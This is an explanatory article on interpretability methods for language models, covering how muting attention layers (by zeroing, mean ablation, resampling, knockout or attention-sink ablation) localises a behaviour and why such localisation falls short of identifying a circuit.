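# Muting attention layers to locate a behaviour in a language model, and why this does not by itself find a circuit

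## What muting an attention layer tests

Muting attention is a technique from interpretability research, which tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A researcher stops the attention in some layers of a trained language model from passing on its usual information, lets the rest of the model run, and records which behaviours change. This is a kind of ablation, which means removing or replacing what a part of a model contributes during a run to see what changes. The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on what attention does inside a layer.

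### The two updates in a layer

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all such models are transformers: stacks of layers, usually some tens of them, that the text passes through in order. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector twice. If h is the residual stream on its way into a layer, then

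h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the output of the layer's attention, and MLP(h′) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that because both updates are additions, whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

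Attention itself consists of several heads that work in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update at position i is a sum over heads, and each head contributes

Σ (j ≤ i) aᵢⱼ · hⱼ W

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j when it updates position i. For each i, these weights sum to 1 over j. The learned matrix W determines what the head reads from position j and how that is added at position i. Attention at one position therefore draws on the vectors at other positions. The MLP formula has no sum over positions, so its output at position i depends only on the vector at position i. The same is true of the normalisation steps, which these formulas omit.

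In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Sightline* and checked the proof by computer. To first order (for small changes), a change in one stretch of the prompt cannot affect a later position unless a chain of attention weights leads from one to the other. They also proved that the reverse does not hold, since a head can give a passage heavy weight even when the output does not depend on it. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which has to predict the next token from the current one alone. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word.

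Hybrid models depart from this design by replacing some attention layers with layers that carry a compressed running summary of the text forward, which can still move information between positions when the ordinary attention is muted. Other models compute the attention and MLP updates in parallel from the same input. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) studies one of these, Pythia-410M, where h″ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h). Muting a layer's attention in the sequential design changes the input to that layer's own MLP block, but in the parallel design the first inputs to change are those of the next layer.

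The simplest way to mute a layer, though not the gentlest, is to set Attn(h) to zero, so that h′ = h. The MLP blocks still compute, and everything that earlier layers moved is still in the residual stream. The experiment therefore tests whether a behaviour needs information to move between tokens in the muted layers, not where the model computes the answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and an MLP block at the position of "France" adds a representation of Paris to the residual stream there. A later attention layer has to carry it to the end of the prompt. Muting that layer removes the answer, even though the lookup happened elsewhere and succeeded.

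The sum above includes the term j = i, since a head can attend to the token it is updating. Zeroing the attention output removes this term too, even though it moves no information between tokens.

### Behaviour, localisation and circuit

In this kind of work, a behaviour is something that a model does on a specified kind of input and that a researcher can score. Repeating a name is a simple example. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B short prompts that state, for instance, that Einstein is my friend and then ask for my friend's name. They checked whether the name appeared in the next twelve tokens. The model writes its answer at the end of the prompt, many tokens after the name, so attention in some layer has to carry information about the name to that point.

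To find out where, they blocked attention to the name in windows of eight neighbouring layers, one window at a time. This is narrower than muting whole layers, but the reasoning is the same. Windows in the first half of the model's 36 layers produced few or no failures. Windows in the second half produced many, especially just past the midpoint and at the end, though a stretch around layer 24 hardly mattered for most of the prompts. This kind of result is a localisation, which is a claim about where in the model a behaviour depends on something and doesn't explain how the behaviour works.

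A circuit is a larger claim than a localisation, which says only that the behaviour breaks without certain layers. It names the model parts and connections that together carry out the behaviour, and says what each part does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, which explains how a model continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appears earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, the model raises the probability of "Dursley". Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" holds information about "Mrs". The second, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed "Mrs" last time, and makes it more likely as the next token.

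A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour when the rest is ablated. Muting tests necessity. He and colleagues also tested sufficiency, by arranging three partial runs of the model so that only the layers inside one window could draw on the name. With windows of eight, ten or twelve layers in the first half, the model never recovered the name. With windows in the second half it often did, and the best of the longer ones came close to full recovery. The two tests can give different results. A part may be necessary but unable to produce the behaviour alone, or it may be sufficient but not necessary because another part can also produce the behaviour.

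In practice, a part can be more or less necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and the degree depends on the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a part found necessary under the tested conditions may have a substitute on other inputs.

### The inference, and the step people add to it

The reasoning behind a muting experiment is short:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and score the behaviour.
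2. Mute the attention in the chosen layers and run the same prompts again.
3. Compare the two scores.
4. If the score has dropped, conclude that on these prompts, and under this way of muting, the behaviour depends on attention in those layers.

The qualifiers in step 4 are needed because muting a layer puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of several models and catalogued the resulting language errors. For the same reason, they treat such results as a stress test of the model rather than as evidence of a part's normal function.

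Researchers often add a fifth step, concluding that the layer copies names, but nothing in the first four steps supports this. The muted layer might instead have carried the wording of the question to the end of the prompt, so that muting it removed the request for the name but left the name itself available. Or the later layers might have received vectors they could not process. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a closely related mistake in work on activation patching, where researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another. They find that intervening on some set of parts changes the output and call those parts "the mechanism", although the experiment has not shown that the behaviour needs them or that no other parts could produce it.

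In the name-copying study, exact copying often depended on the other words of the prompt attending to the name, which a label like "the copying layers" would hide. When He and colleagues blocked that attention but left the final position free to attend to everything, the model often gave a different name for the right person, such as "George" for "Orwell". On the two prompt templates where they followed this up, allowing that attention in layers 5 and 6 alone restored much of the exact copying. Allowing it only in layers 12 and 13, or only in layers 19 and 20, also helped substantially. The window test had shown almost no effect in the first half of the model, presumably because several layers can each play this role, and blocking one window leaves the others.

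A clearer case of the fifth step going wrong comes from hybrid models. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. This model groups its linear-attention layers (the kind that keeps a running summary) in blocks of three, with one ordinary attention layer after each block. Zeroing the linear attention in the first block cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, but accuracy returned to 1.00 when they replaced the block with a linear map that processes each token separately. The lookup therefore needed something from the block, but did not need it to move information between positions. The zeroing result alone could have suggested, wrongly, that the lookup relied on the block to gather information from across the list. The original block was still useful for other things, since replacing it with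 the linear map raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

Zeng and colleagues found the opposite mismatch further up. Removing the block just before the layer that performs the lookup left accuracy at 1.00, but the lookup layer's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered correctly only because later attention layers compensated, so accuracy alone would have made the block look unnecessary. When they copied in that block's output at the final position from a prompt that asked about a different key, the model gave the other key's value in 99 per cent of cases. The block therefore determines which entry the model retrieves, at least when it is present.

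### Lesions, knockouts and heads

The logic is much older than language models. Paul Broca in 1861 and Carl Wernicke in 1874 linked different losses of language to damage in specific regions of the brain, and neurologists have mapped functions from lesions ever since. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues for this method because damage shows which regions a task needs, whereas brain imaging shows which are active during it. Geneticists use the same reasoning when they knock out a gene and see which traits change.

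Researchers in both fields also know that this inference can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a chip whose workings are fully known, from an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were needed for only one game, so a lesion researcher might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition and none of them is specific to a game. The label was wrong even though their lesions were cleaner than any in a brain and the four-step inference held for every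 transistor.

Early ablation studies of language models targeted single heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the method to 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little. Olsson and colleagues then ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers. They called this "knocking out" heads, a term from genetics, and compared it to studying patients with an injury to one part of the brain. In their small models without MLP blocks, knocking out induction heads removed almost all of the improvement in prediction that comes from a longer context. They considered the same evidence only suggestive for models with MLP blocks, and they did not ablate their largest models. They also warned that when two heads do similar things, removing one can understate how much it matters.

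### Why whole layers

Testing every head takes one evaluation per head. That was manageable for BERT, but Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total. Removing them two at a time, to check whether heads compensate for one another, means testing 662,976 pairs. Muting whole layers takes only 36 evaluations, and muting every window of eight neighbouring layers takes another 29. A researcher can run all of these on a decent set of prompts and get a first idea of which layers to examine.

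Muting several layers together can also reveal effects that muting a single layer misses. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, removing the linear attention from all three layers of the block before the lookup layer cut Zeng and colleagues' accuracy score to 0.13, while removing it from any one of those layers left the score at 0.90 or above. Roll and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model. Damaging a single layer produced language errors in models of about one billion parameters, but in a model of seven billion they detected errors only after damaging several layers together.

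Muting whole layers locates a behaviour only coarsely. A window of eight layers in Qwen3-8B contains 256 heads, and the score can drop by the same amount whether the behaviour depends on two of them or two hundred.

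## How to switch a layer's attention off

A researcher can set a layer's attention output to zero, replace it with a less drastic value, or let the attention run but restrict the tokens it draws on. These methods remove different things from the model and can give opposite results on the same head or layer. A claim that a behaviour needs the attention in layer 12 therefore means little without the name of the method.

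### Replacing the output

Let A(x) stand for what the layer's attention adds to the residual stream on prompt x, with one vector for each token position. A researcher who replaces this output with r computes

h′ = h + r

and the methods differ only in the choice of r.

Zeroing uses r = 0. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common implementation, in which each head k of the layer has a gate ξₖ that is either 1 or 0:

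A(x) = Σₖ ξₖ · headₖ(x)

Setting every gate to 0 mutes the layer, while setting every gate to 1 leaves it intact. The gates act at all token positions and don't change the model's weights. Later layers read the residual stream, so muting a layer also removes whatever they would have computed from its output. Zeroing tests whether the behaviour needs anything at all that this attention adds, which is why Kadem and Zheng regard it as a clear test of necessity.

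Some of what the attention adds may be the same on every prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two terms, and the same split works for a whole layer:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the layer's average output over a set of reference prompts, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on prompt x. Zeroing removes both terms. Mean ablation sets r = μ, which removes only δ(x). It therefore tests whether the behaviour depends on what the layer adds for this particular prompt.

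The content of μ depends on the reference prompts. Li and Subramani (2026) average separately at each token position in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using all reference prompts long enough to have that position. If every reference prompt asks for a friend's name, μ still contains the information that the prompt asks for a name, and loses only the friend's identity. An average over ordinary web text would also remove most of the information about the request.

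Resampling sets r = A(x′), the layer's output on one other prompt x′, so the layer passes on real content from the wrong prompt. If x′ is random, everything about the content changes at once. Researchers often choose an x′ that differs from x in only one respect, such as the names in a sentence, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. This is activation patching used as an ablation.

A resampled output can also push the model towards the answer that fits x′, which takes the score below chance. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the lowest value of the accuracy measure was about 0.5 when the researchers zeroed parts of a model, but 0 when they swapped in values from another input. Several attribution methods, which score how much each part matters, did well under swapping but much worse under zeroing.

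Li and Janson (2024) argued in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that zeroing, averaging and resampling all do more than remove information. They use "deletion" for the loss of what the part carried about the prompt, and "spoofing" for the way the replacement can mislead later layers. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may clash with the rest of the residual stream in a way that no training text produced. Only the effect of deletion measures how much the model relies on the part.

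Their remedy is to replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the part fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. The constant a\* is the one that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, and that average cannot be lower than the damage done by a\*. Any damage beyond that of a\* must therefore come from spoofing.

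Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early open model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median head or MLP block, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. They also ranked the parts by how much each mattered under each method, and compared these rankings with the one from swapping in prompts with different names. The best constant agreed most closely with it (a rank correlation of 0.91), followed by mean ablation and random resampling (both 0.83) and then zeroing (0.59).

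Few researchers would want to run an optimisation to find the best constant for every window of layers. Like the mean, this constant can also supply whatever one task's prompts have in common, because the researcher fits it to those prompts.

### What zeroing does to an unrelated feature

Replacing a layer's attention output with zeros can distort what later layers read, as an invented example with three numbers shows. Before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Suppose the stream holds 3 in the direction of a feature unrelated to the layer under study. The layer's attention adds 5 in a constant direction on every prompt, and +1 or −1 in an informative direction, depending on the prompt. The vector is then (5, ±1, 3) and its length is √35 ≈ 5.92, so later blocks read the unrelated feature as 3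 / 5.92 ≈ 0.51.

| | Vector before division | Constant direction | Informative direction | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (5, ±1, 3) | 0.85 | ±0.17 | 0.51 |
| Zeroing | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean ablation | (5, 0, 3) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Resampling | (5, ±1, 3), sign from another prompt | 0.85 | ±0.17, wrong half the time | 0.51 |

Zeroing has nearly doubled the unrelated feature's value in the input to later layers, although the muted layer never changed that feature. If a later MLP block responds only when the feature exceeds 0.8, it now responds on every prompt, and some behaviour that never depended on the muted layer changes. Later layers also lose the constant 5, which their weights may have come to depend on during training. Mean ablation removes the informative part and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

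The choice between mean ablation and zeroing matters much here only because the constant part is large. If the layer added 0.5 in the constant direction instead of 5, the unrelated feature would read 0.94 in the intact model, 0.99 after mean ablation and 1.00 after zeroing.

Mean ablation can also disturb unrelated features, so *Beyond Importance* (2026) overstates the case when it describes the method as removal "without distributional shock". With ±5 in the informative direction instead of ±1, the unrelated feature would read 0.39 in the intact model and 0.51 after mean ablation, because +5 and −5 average to 0, a value the layer never produces. Resampling would keep the reading at 0.39 but send the wrong sign half the time.

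### Changing the attention weights

All the methods so far also remove what a head takes from the very token it is updating. A researcher who wants to stop only the movement between tokens can leave the output alone and change the attention weights. Each head computes a score sᵢⱼ for every pair of positions, and the softmax function turns these scores into the weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ (k ≤ i) exp(sᵢₖ)

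Attention knockout sets the score sᵢⱼ to −∞ for chosen pairs of positions before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) = 0, position i then gives position j no weight. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to removing the token from the head's attention. The other weights still sum to 1, so they grow. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the token with 0.5 leaves 0.6 and 0.4 on the other two. Setting the 0.5 to zero after the softmax would leave them at 0.3 and 0.2 and usually shrink the head's output.

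Knockout tests whether the behaviour depends on some tokens attending directly to certain others in those layers. He et al. used it to block attention to the friend's name in Qwen3-8B. The information can still arrive indirectly if an unblocked token picks it up and passes it on.

Attention-sink ablation blocks every token except two:

sᵢⱼ = −∞ unless j = i or j = 1

In a muted layer, a token can attend only to itself and to the first token of the text. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *How Language Models Process Negation* to find which layers a model needs to handle the word "not". They based it on earlier work on attention sinks, which suggested that heads attend to the first token by default when they have no particular function. In the models they studied, the first token marks the beginning of the text. It can attend only to itself, so its vector holds no information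 about the rest of the prompt. A muted layer's attention therefore gives a token nothing from elsewhere in the prompt, but keeps the token's own contribution and whatever the layer adds by default.

In practice this is knockout applied to all the other tokens, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but their motive is to keep the model close to its normal range. In support, they report that in six models of roughly seven billion parameters, the last token already gave between 63.9 and 79.5 per cent of its attention to itself and the first token, averaged over all layers, heads and prompts.

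That average is more reassuring about idle heads than about busy ones. If a head gives these two tokens only 5 per cent of its weight, blocking everything else scales that 5 per cent up twentyfold, and the head's output may be nothing like usual. Such heads are often the ones a researcher is looking for. Prompts that do not begin with a marker cause another problem, because their first token is an ordinary word and the ablation lets every later token attend to it.

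Uniform attention replaces the weights with an even spread:

aᵢⱼ = 1/i for every j ≤ i

With uniform attention, a head still mixes in information from all earlier tokens but can no longer select among them. This tests whether the behaviour needs selective attention, not whether it needs attention at all. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 270 small transformers that they had trained to classify strings of parentheses. Making attention uniform in every head at once lowered accuracy on the familiar kind of string by only 0.6 per cent on average. On an unfamiliar kind, accuracy changed substantially, falling in some models and rising in others, and mean ablation gave the same pattern. The small drop on familiar strings does not show that these models could do without attention there, because earlier theoretical work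 had proved that uniform attention is enough to check whether parentheses balance.

These three methods act on softmax weights, which the linear-attention layers of a hybrid model do not have, so a researcher has to replace the output of those layers. Zeng and colleagues replaced a block with a linear map, which comes closest to attention-sink ablation because it stopped only the movement of information between tokens.

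### Whether later layers keep their attention weights

Muting one layer changes where later layers attend, because they compute their scores from the altered residual stream. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, distinguish full ablation, which lets this happen, from pattern-preserving ablation, which prevents it in two runs:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and record the attention weights of every head in every layer.
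2. Run the same prompt again with the chosen heads ablated, and have the other heads use the recorded weights instead of computing new ones.

An attention head outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, where the queries Q and keys K, both of dimension d, determine the attention weights, and the values V are the content the head moves. Full ablation changes all three in later layers. Pattern-preserving ablation changes only V, which tests whether the behaviour needs the content that the ablated heads supplied when the attention weights are held fixed.

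Aoyama and Wilcox found that the two methods gave similar results. They ablated one head at a time, in models with at most 24 layers, and measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times. Ablating whole layers may give different results. In Zeng and colleagues' hybrid model, the lookup layer largely stopped attending to the right entry when the block before it was removed. Using recorded attention weights would have kept the lookup layer attending to that entry and hidden the block's most important effect.

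Recorded weights prevent the spurious damage that occurs when the ablation distorts later heads' input and makes them attend to the wrong tokens. They also stop later heads from shifting their attention to compensate for the muted layer. If a behaviour breaks under full ablation but survives with recorded weights, it probably depends on the muted layer's influence on where later heads attend.

### How much the choice matters

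In May 2026 an independent researcher reported conflicting results from zeroing and mean ablation. The researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few learned features, on layer 12 of the open model Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word, and the researcher wanted to find the head that drives it. Over 2,000 prompts with a repeated token, zeroing the head L12H3 cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, and the researcher half drafted a report that this head drives the feature. But mean ablation of the same head raised the activation by 7 per cent, and under mean ablation no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14 per cent.

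The two interventions differ only by μ, the head's average output, so the drop came from losing that average and not from anything that varied between prompts. Mean ablation may still have given the wrong answer, because μ was computed from the same 2,000 prompts, all of which contain a repetition, and so may itself carry part of the signal that the feature responds to. An average over prompts without repetitions could have settled this. The experiment covers only one model and one layer, and even there the two methods did not always disagree. When the researcher ablated a different head, a related feature, for repeated phrasing, fell by about 30 per cent under both methods.

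Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found something very like the constant 5 in the invented example. They split the weights of a four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces and looked for the pieces the model needs to close the bracket in "< u , v". The intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating all but one of the relevant output pieces in the last attention layer lowered this only to 0.498. The remaining piece behaves like a constant bias, and ablating it essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is probably because it sets the typical size of the activations, rather than doing anything sophisticated.

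Zeroing that layer would also remove the constant, bias-like piece, making the layer look indispensable for closing brackets. The attention layer before it has a similar piece, but there the probability fell below 0.001 when that piece was kept and the layer's other output pieces were ablated. This test was harsher, because it chose further ablations to do the most damage. Still, the earlier layer's attention seems to carry something that the prediction needs. An ablation that spares the constant piece could reveal this difference between the two layers, which zeroing would hide.

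The choice also affects sufficiency scores for whole circuits. In the original study of a well-known circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one when all other heads were mean-ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, and the figure was close to 150 per cent.

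They also tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when they used resampling instead of mean ablation outside the circuit. This is partly because a model given only averages is still right a third of the time by chance, while resampled values push it towards another athlete's sport. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods, so the evidence that the model needs these parts held up better than the evidence that they are enough on their own. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

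*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found sufficiency scores unstable, in this case under zeroing. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set of heads preserved about 70 per cent of the accuracy when the researchers zeroed all the other heads, but zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by less than 6 per cent. One explanation the paper offers is that zeroing the other heads also removed some that had been interfering.

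However, a good deal of evidence suggests that zeroing and mean ablation often agree. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on five models and six tasks with both methods and reached the same conclusions. When they ablated sets of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems cut the score by 40.6 per cent with zeroing and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, a difference well within the spread between samples. In *Beyond Importance*, the same MLP block ranked as the most important part of GPT-2 small for recalling facts, whether the researchers zeroed, averaged or swapped its output.

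*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the one per cent of units most involved in judging grammar, and compared the accuracy drops under zeroing and mean ablation. In five models the drops correlated at 0.988 or more, and the average activations were almost exactly zero. The two methods are the same operation when μ is zero, which helps to explain the agreement. The correlation was lower in Gemma, at 0.766, and lowest in GPT-2, at 0.541, where the averages often differ clearly from zero. A researcher can check whether μ is close to zero before muting anything, by comparing its length with the typical length of A(x).

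Resampling from unrelated text usually does more damage than using zeros or means. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons (single numbers inside the heads' outputs) in Mistral 7B. The intact model predicts the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent with means, 48 per cent with zeros, and between 18 and 27 per cent with values from random text. Using each neuron's most common value did the least damage, with accuracy at 51 per cent. A mean can fall between two common values and match neither, as in the example with ±5.

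### Choosing a method

Most layer-muting experiments test whether a behaviour needs information to move between tokens in a layer. Attention-sink ablation is the best method for this, because it stops that movement but keeps the token's own contribution and the layer's default output. Knockout is better for testing whether particular tokens matter, and uniform attention is better for testing whether it matters which tokens the layer attends to. Two other methods test whether the behaviour depends on the content of the layer's output. Mean ablation removes everything specific to the prompt, and resampling from a minimally changed prompt removes one fact at a time.

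Zeroing is practical because it needs no reference prompts, so two laboratories that zero the same layer are doing the same thing. It also suits questions about whether a model could run without a layer, or which parts it would take to rebuild a behaviour from nothing, because the constant part of the layer's output should then count as part of what the layer does. *Thinking Sparks!* gives a weaker reason for preferring it. In preliminary runs, mean ablation lowered a score from about 60 to about 50 whichever of two groups of heads was ablated, so the paper used zeroing instead and treated the results only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. But the two groups may have mattered equally, so finding a difference between them would not show that zeroing is more accurate.

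It is sensible to choose a method that suits the question before running anything, then repeat the test with a method that treats the layer's constant output differently. If zeroing breaks the behaviour but mean ablation and attention-sink ablation leave it intact, the behaviour most likely broke because the layer's constant output was lost, and the result is not evidence that the layer moves information. If only mean ablation leaves the behaviour intact, the next step is to recompute the mean from ordinary text, since the first mean may have contained what the behaviour needed.

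## Which layers and which tokens to mute

Researchers usually sweep through the model, muting one set of layers after another. Different sweeps of the same model can point to different layers, so it helps to know what each would show in a simple case.

### Five ways to sweep the layers

A researcher can mute:

- one layer at a time
- a window of neighbouring layers, moved along one layer at a time
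- all layers at once, as a reference for how much damage there is to locate
- the first layer, then the first two, then the first three, and so on (a forward cumulative sweep)
- the last layer, then the last two, and so on (a backward cumulative sweep).

Muting attention in every layer is informative only if the muting is limited to particular tokens. If attention is off for all tokens in every layer, no token receives information from the rest of the prompt, so any behaviour that depends on context must fail.

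The table below gives the results for an invented model with 32 layers, numbered from 1. It assumes that the behaviour either works or fails, and that muting has no side effects.

| Layers that move the information | Single layers that break the behaviour | Centres of seven-layer windows that break it | Forward sweep breaks it at | Backward sweep breaks it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 20 | 17 to 23 | 20 | 20 |
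| Layers 20 to 23, all necessary | 20 to 23 | 17 to 26 | 20 | 23 |
| Layers 20 to 23, any one sufficient | none | 20 to 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Layers 10 and 25, either sufficient | none | none | 25 | 10 |

Muting a window of layers makes it harder to tell which layers matter. If only layer 20 matters, a seven-layer window has an effect at all seven centres from layer 17 (which mutes layers 14 to 20) to layer 23 (layers 20 to 26). The width of a peak therefore doesn't show how many layers are involved, and more layers can even produce a narrower peak. If any one of four adjacent layers is sufficient for the behaviour, the peak is only four centres wide, because a window has to mute all four layers to have an effect.

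Comparing the two cumulative sweeps helps tell these cases apart. If the behaviour needs several layers, the forward sweep breaks it at the first of them and the backward sweep at the last. If the layers can replace one another, the forward sweep breaks it at the last and the backward sweep at the first. Cumulative sweeps also detect the pair of distant layers in the last row, which no window of seven layers can cover.

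The pattern is seldom this clean, because real scores fall gradually and muting twenty layers can break a model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Labels also cause confusion, since some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1, and some label a window by its centre and others by its first layer. For a window of seven layers, labelling by the first layer instead of the centre shifts the reported peak by three layers.

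### How wide a window should be

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They tested windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer. Windows of one or three layers gave shallow, noisy drops, which they attribute to information easily bypassing such a narrow block. With eleven layers, the drop from blocking the last token's attention to the question spread over a much wider range of layers, and the curve no longer showed where the transfer from the question to the last token ended.

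Windows of seven and nine layers both gave clear results. Suharitdamrong and colleagues chose seven because a window of nine began to hide the recovery at the end of the transfer, and would have covered almost a third of the larger version of their model, which has only 28 layers compared with 36 in the smaller one. They chose by looking at the curves for one type of question, which is reasonable for exploration. But a clean curve doesn't prove that the width is right, so it is better to publish results for several widths.

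*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) compared windows of 1 to 15 layers in models built on Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text. The critical region stayed in the same place, but the curves changed from short surges to smooth, diffuse shapes as the window widened. The paper recommends narrower windows for smaller models, since nine layers can be 37.5 per cent of a small model.

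Muting a wider window of layers produces a larger effect. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked three models to name the objects in a picture and to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. They stopped the tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens in four layers at a time, and compared the results with blocking all layers. Accuracy fell most when they blocked early to middle layers in the two LLaVA models and middle to late layers in InternVL. Blocking one layer at a time had a weaker effect, particularly on naming. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the models gather information about the object over several layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also found that no single layer reproduced the effect of a four-layer window, because several layers read the same name.

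Part of this amplification may come from the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effect of restoring MLP outputs across a window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak effect for the window was typically at least 20 per cent higher. The paper suggests that restoring several layers together has non-linear effects, and warns that windows can make a weak localisation look strong. The experiment did not mute attention, but the effects of muting need not add up either. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patched windows of two and four layers, therefore does not treat a larger window effect as evidence that every layer in the window performs the same operation.

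Muting a window of layers is most useful for finding a region, which the researcher can then test layer by layer. If no single layer in the region has much effect, the claim should be about the region as a whole.

### Bottlenecks and distributed routes

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It blocks attention to the images or the text in all layers, in single layers, and in centred windows of three, five and seven layers, and gives a rule for comparing the results. If blocking it in all layers is destructive but blocking it in any one window does little damage, the route is probably spread across many layers. If blocking it in one narrow window causes a large drop, the layers in that window are a candidate bottleneck.

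The model π0.5 normally succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts at a set of ten long tasks. When Shi and colleagues blocked the tokens that produce its actions from attending to the images in every layer, it never succeeded. When they swept the block through the layers instead, success fell to 4 per cent at the most vulnerable point, which suggests a bottleneck. Blocking attention to the text in every layer cut success to 39 per cent, but success stayed close to normal throughout the layer-wise sweep.

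A second model, OpenVLA, fits the rule less well. Its success rate on the same tasks fell from 58 per cent to zero when Shi and colleagues stopped the action tokens from attending to the text in every layer. It also fell to zero at several points in the sweep, when they blocked the text in only a window of layers. They conclude that the critical information is more broadly distributed in OpenVLA, but under their own rule a distributed route should survive local blocking. Several layers seem to be individually necessary in OpenVLA, although wide windows would also make the vulnerable region look larger.

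The result also depends on the width of the window, which is the number of neighbouring layers muted together. Suppose any one of five neighbouring layers can carry the information. Muting three layers at a time leaves the behaviour intact, so the route looks distributed. A window of seven can cover all five, which makes them look like a bottleneck.

### Where a transfer ends

A backward sweep can show the layer after which a behaviour no longer depends on attention. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) zeroed the attention output of Llama-3-8B from a chosen layer to the last while the model added two numbers with a three-digit sum. On problems that the intact model got right, muting layers 17 to 32 cut accuracy to about zero, but muting layers 18 to 32, almost half of the model's attention layers, left it at 99.9 per cent or more.

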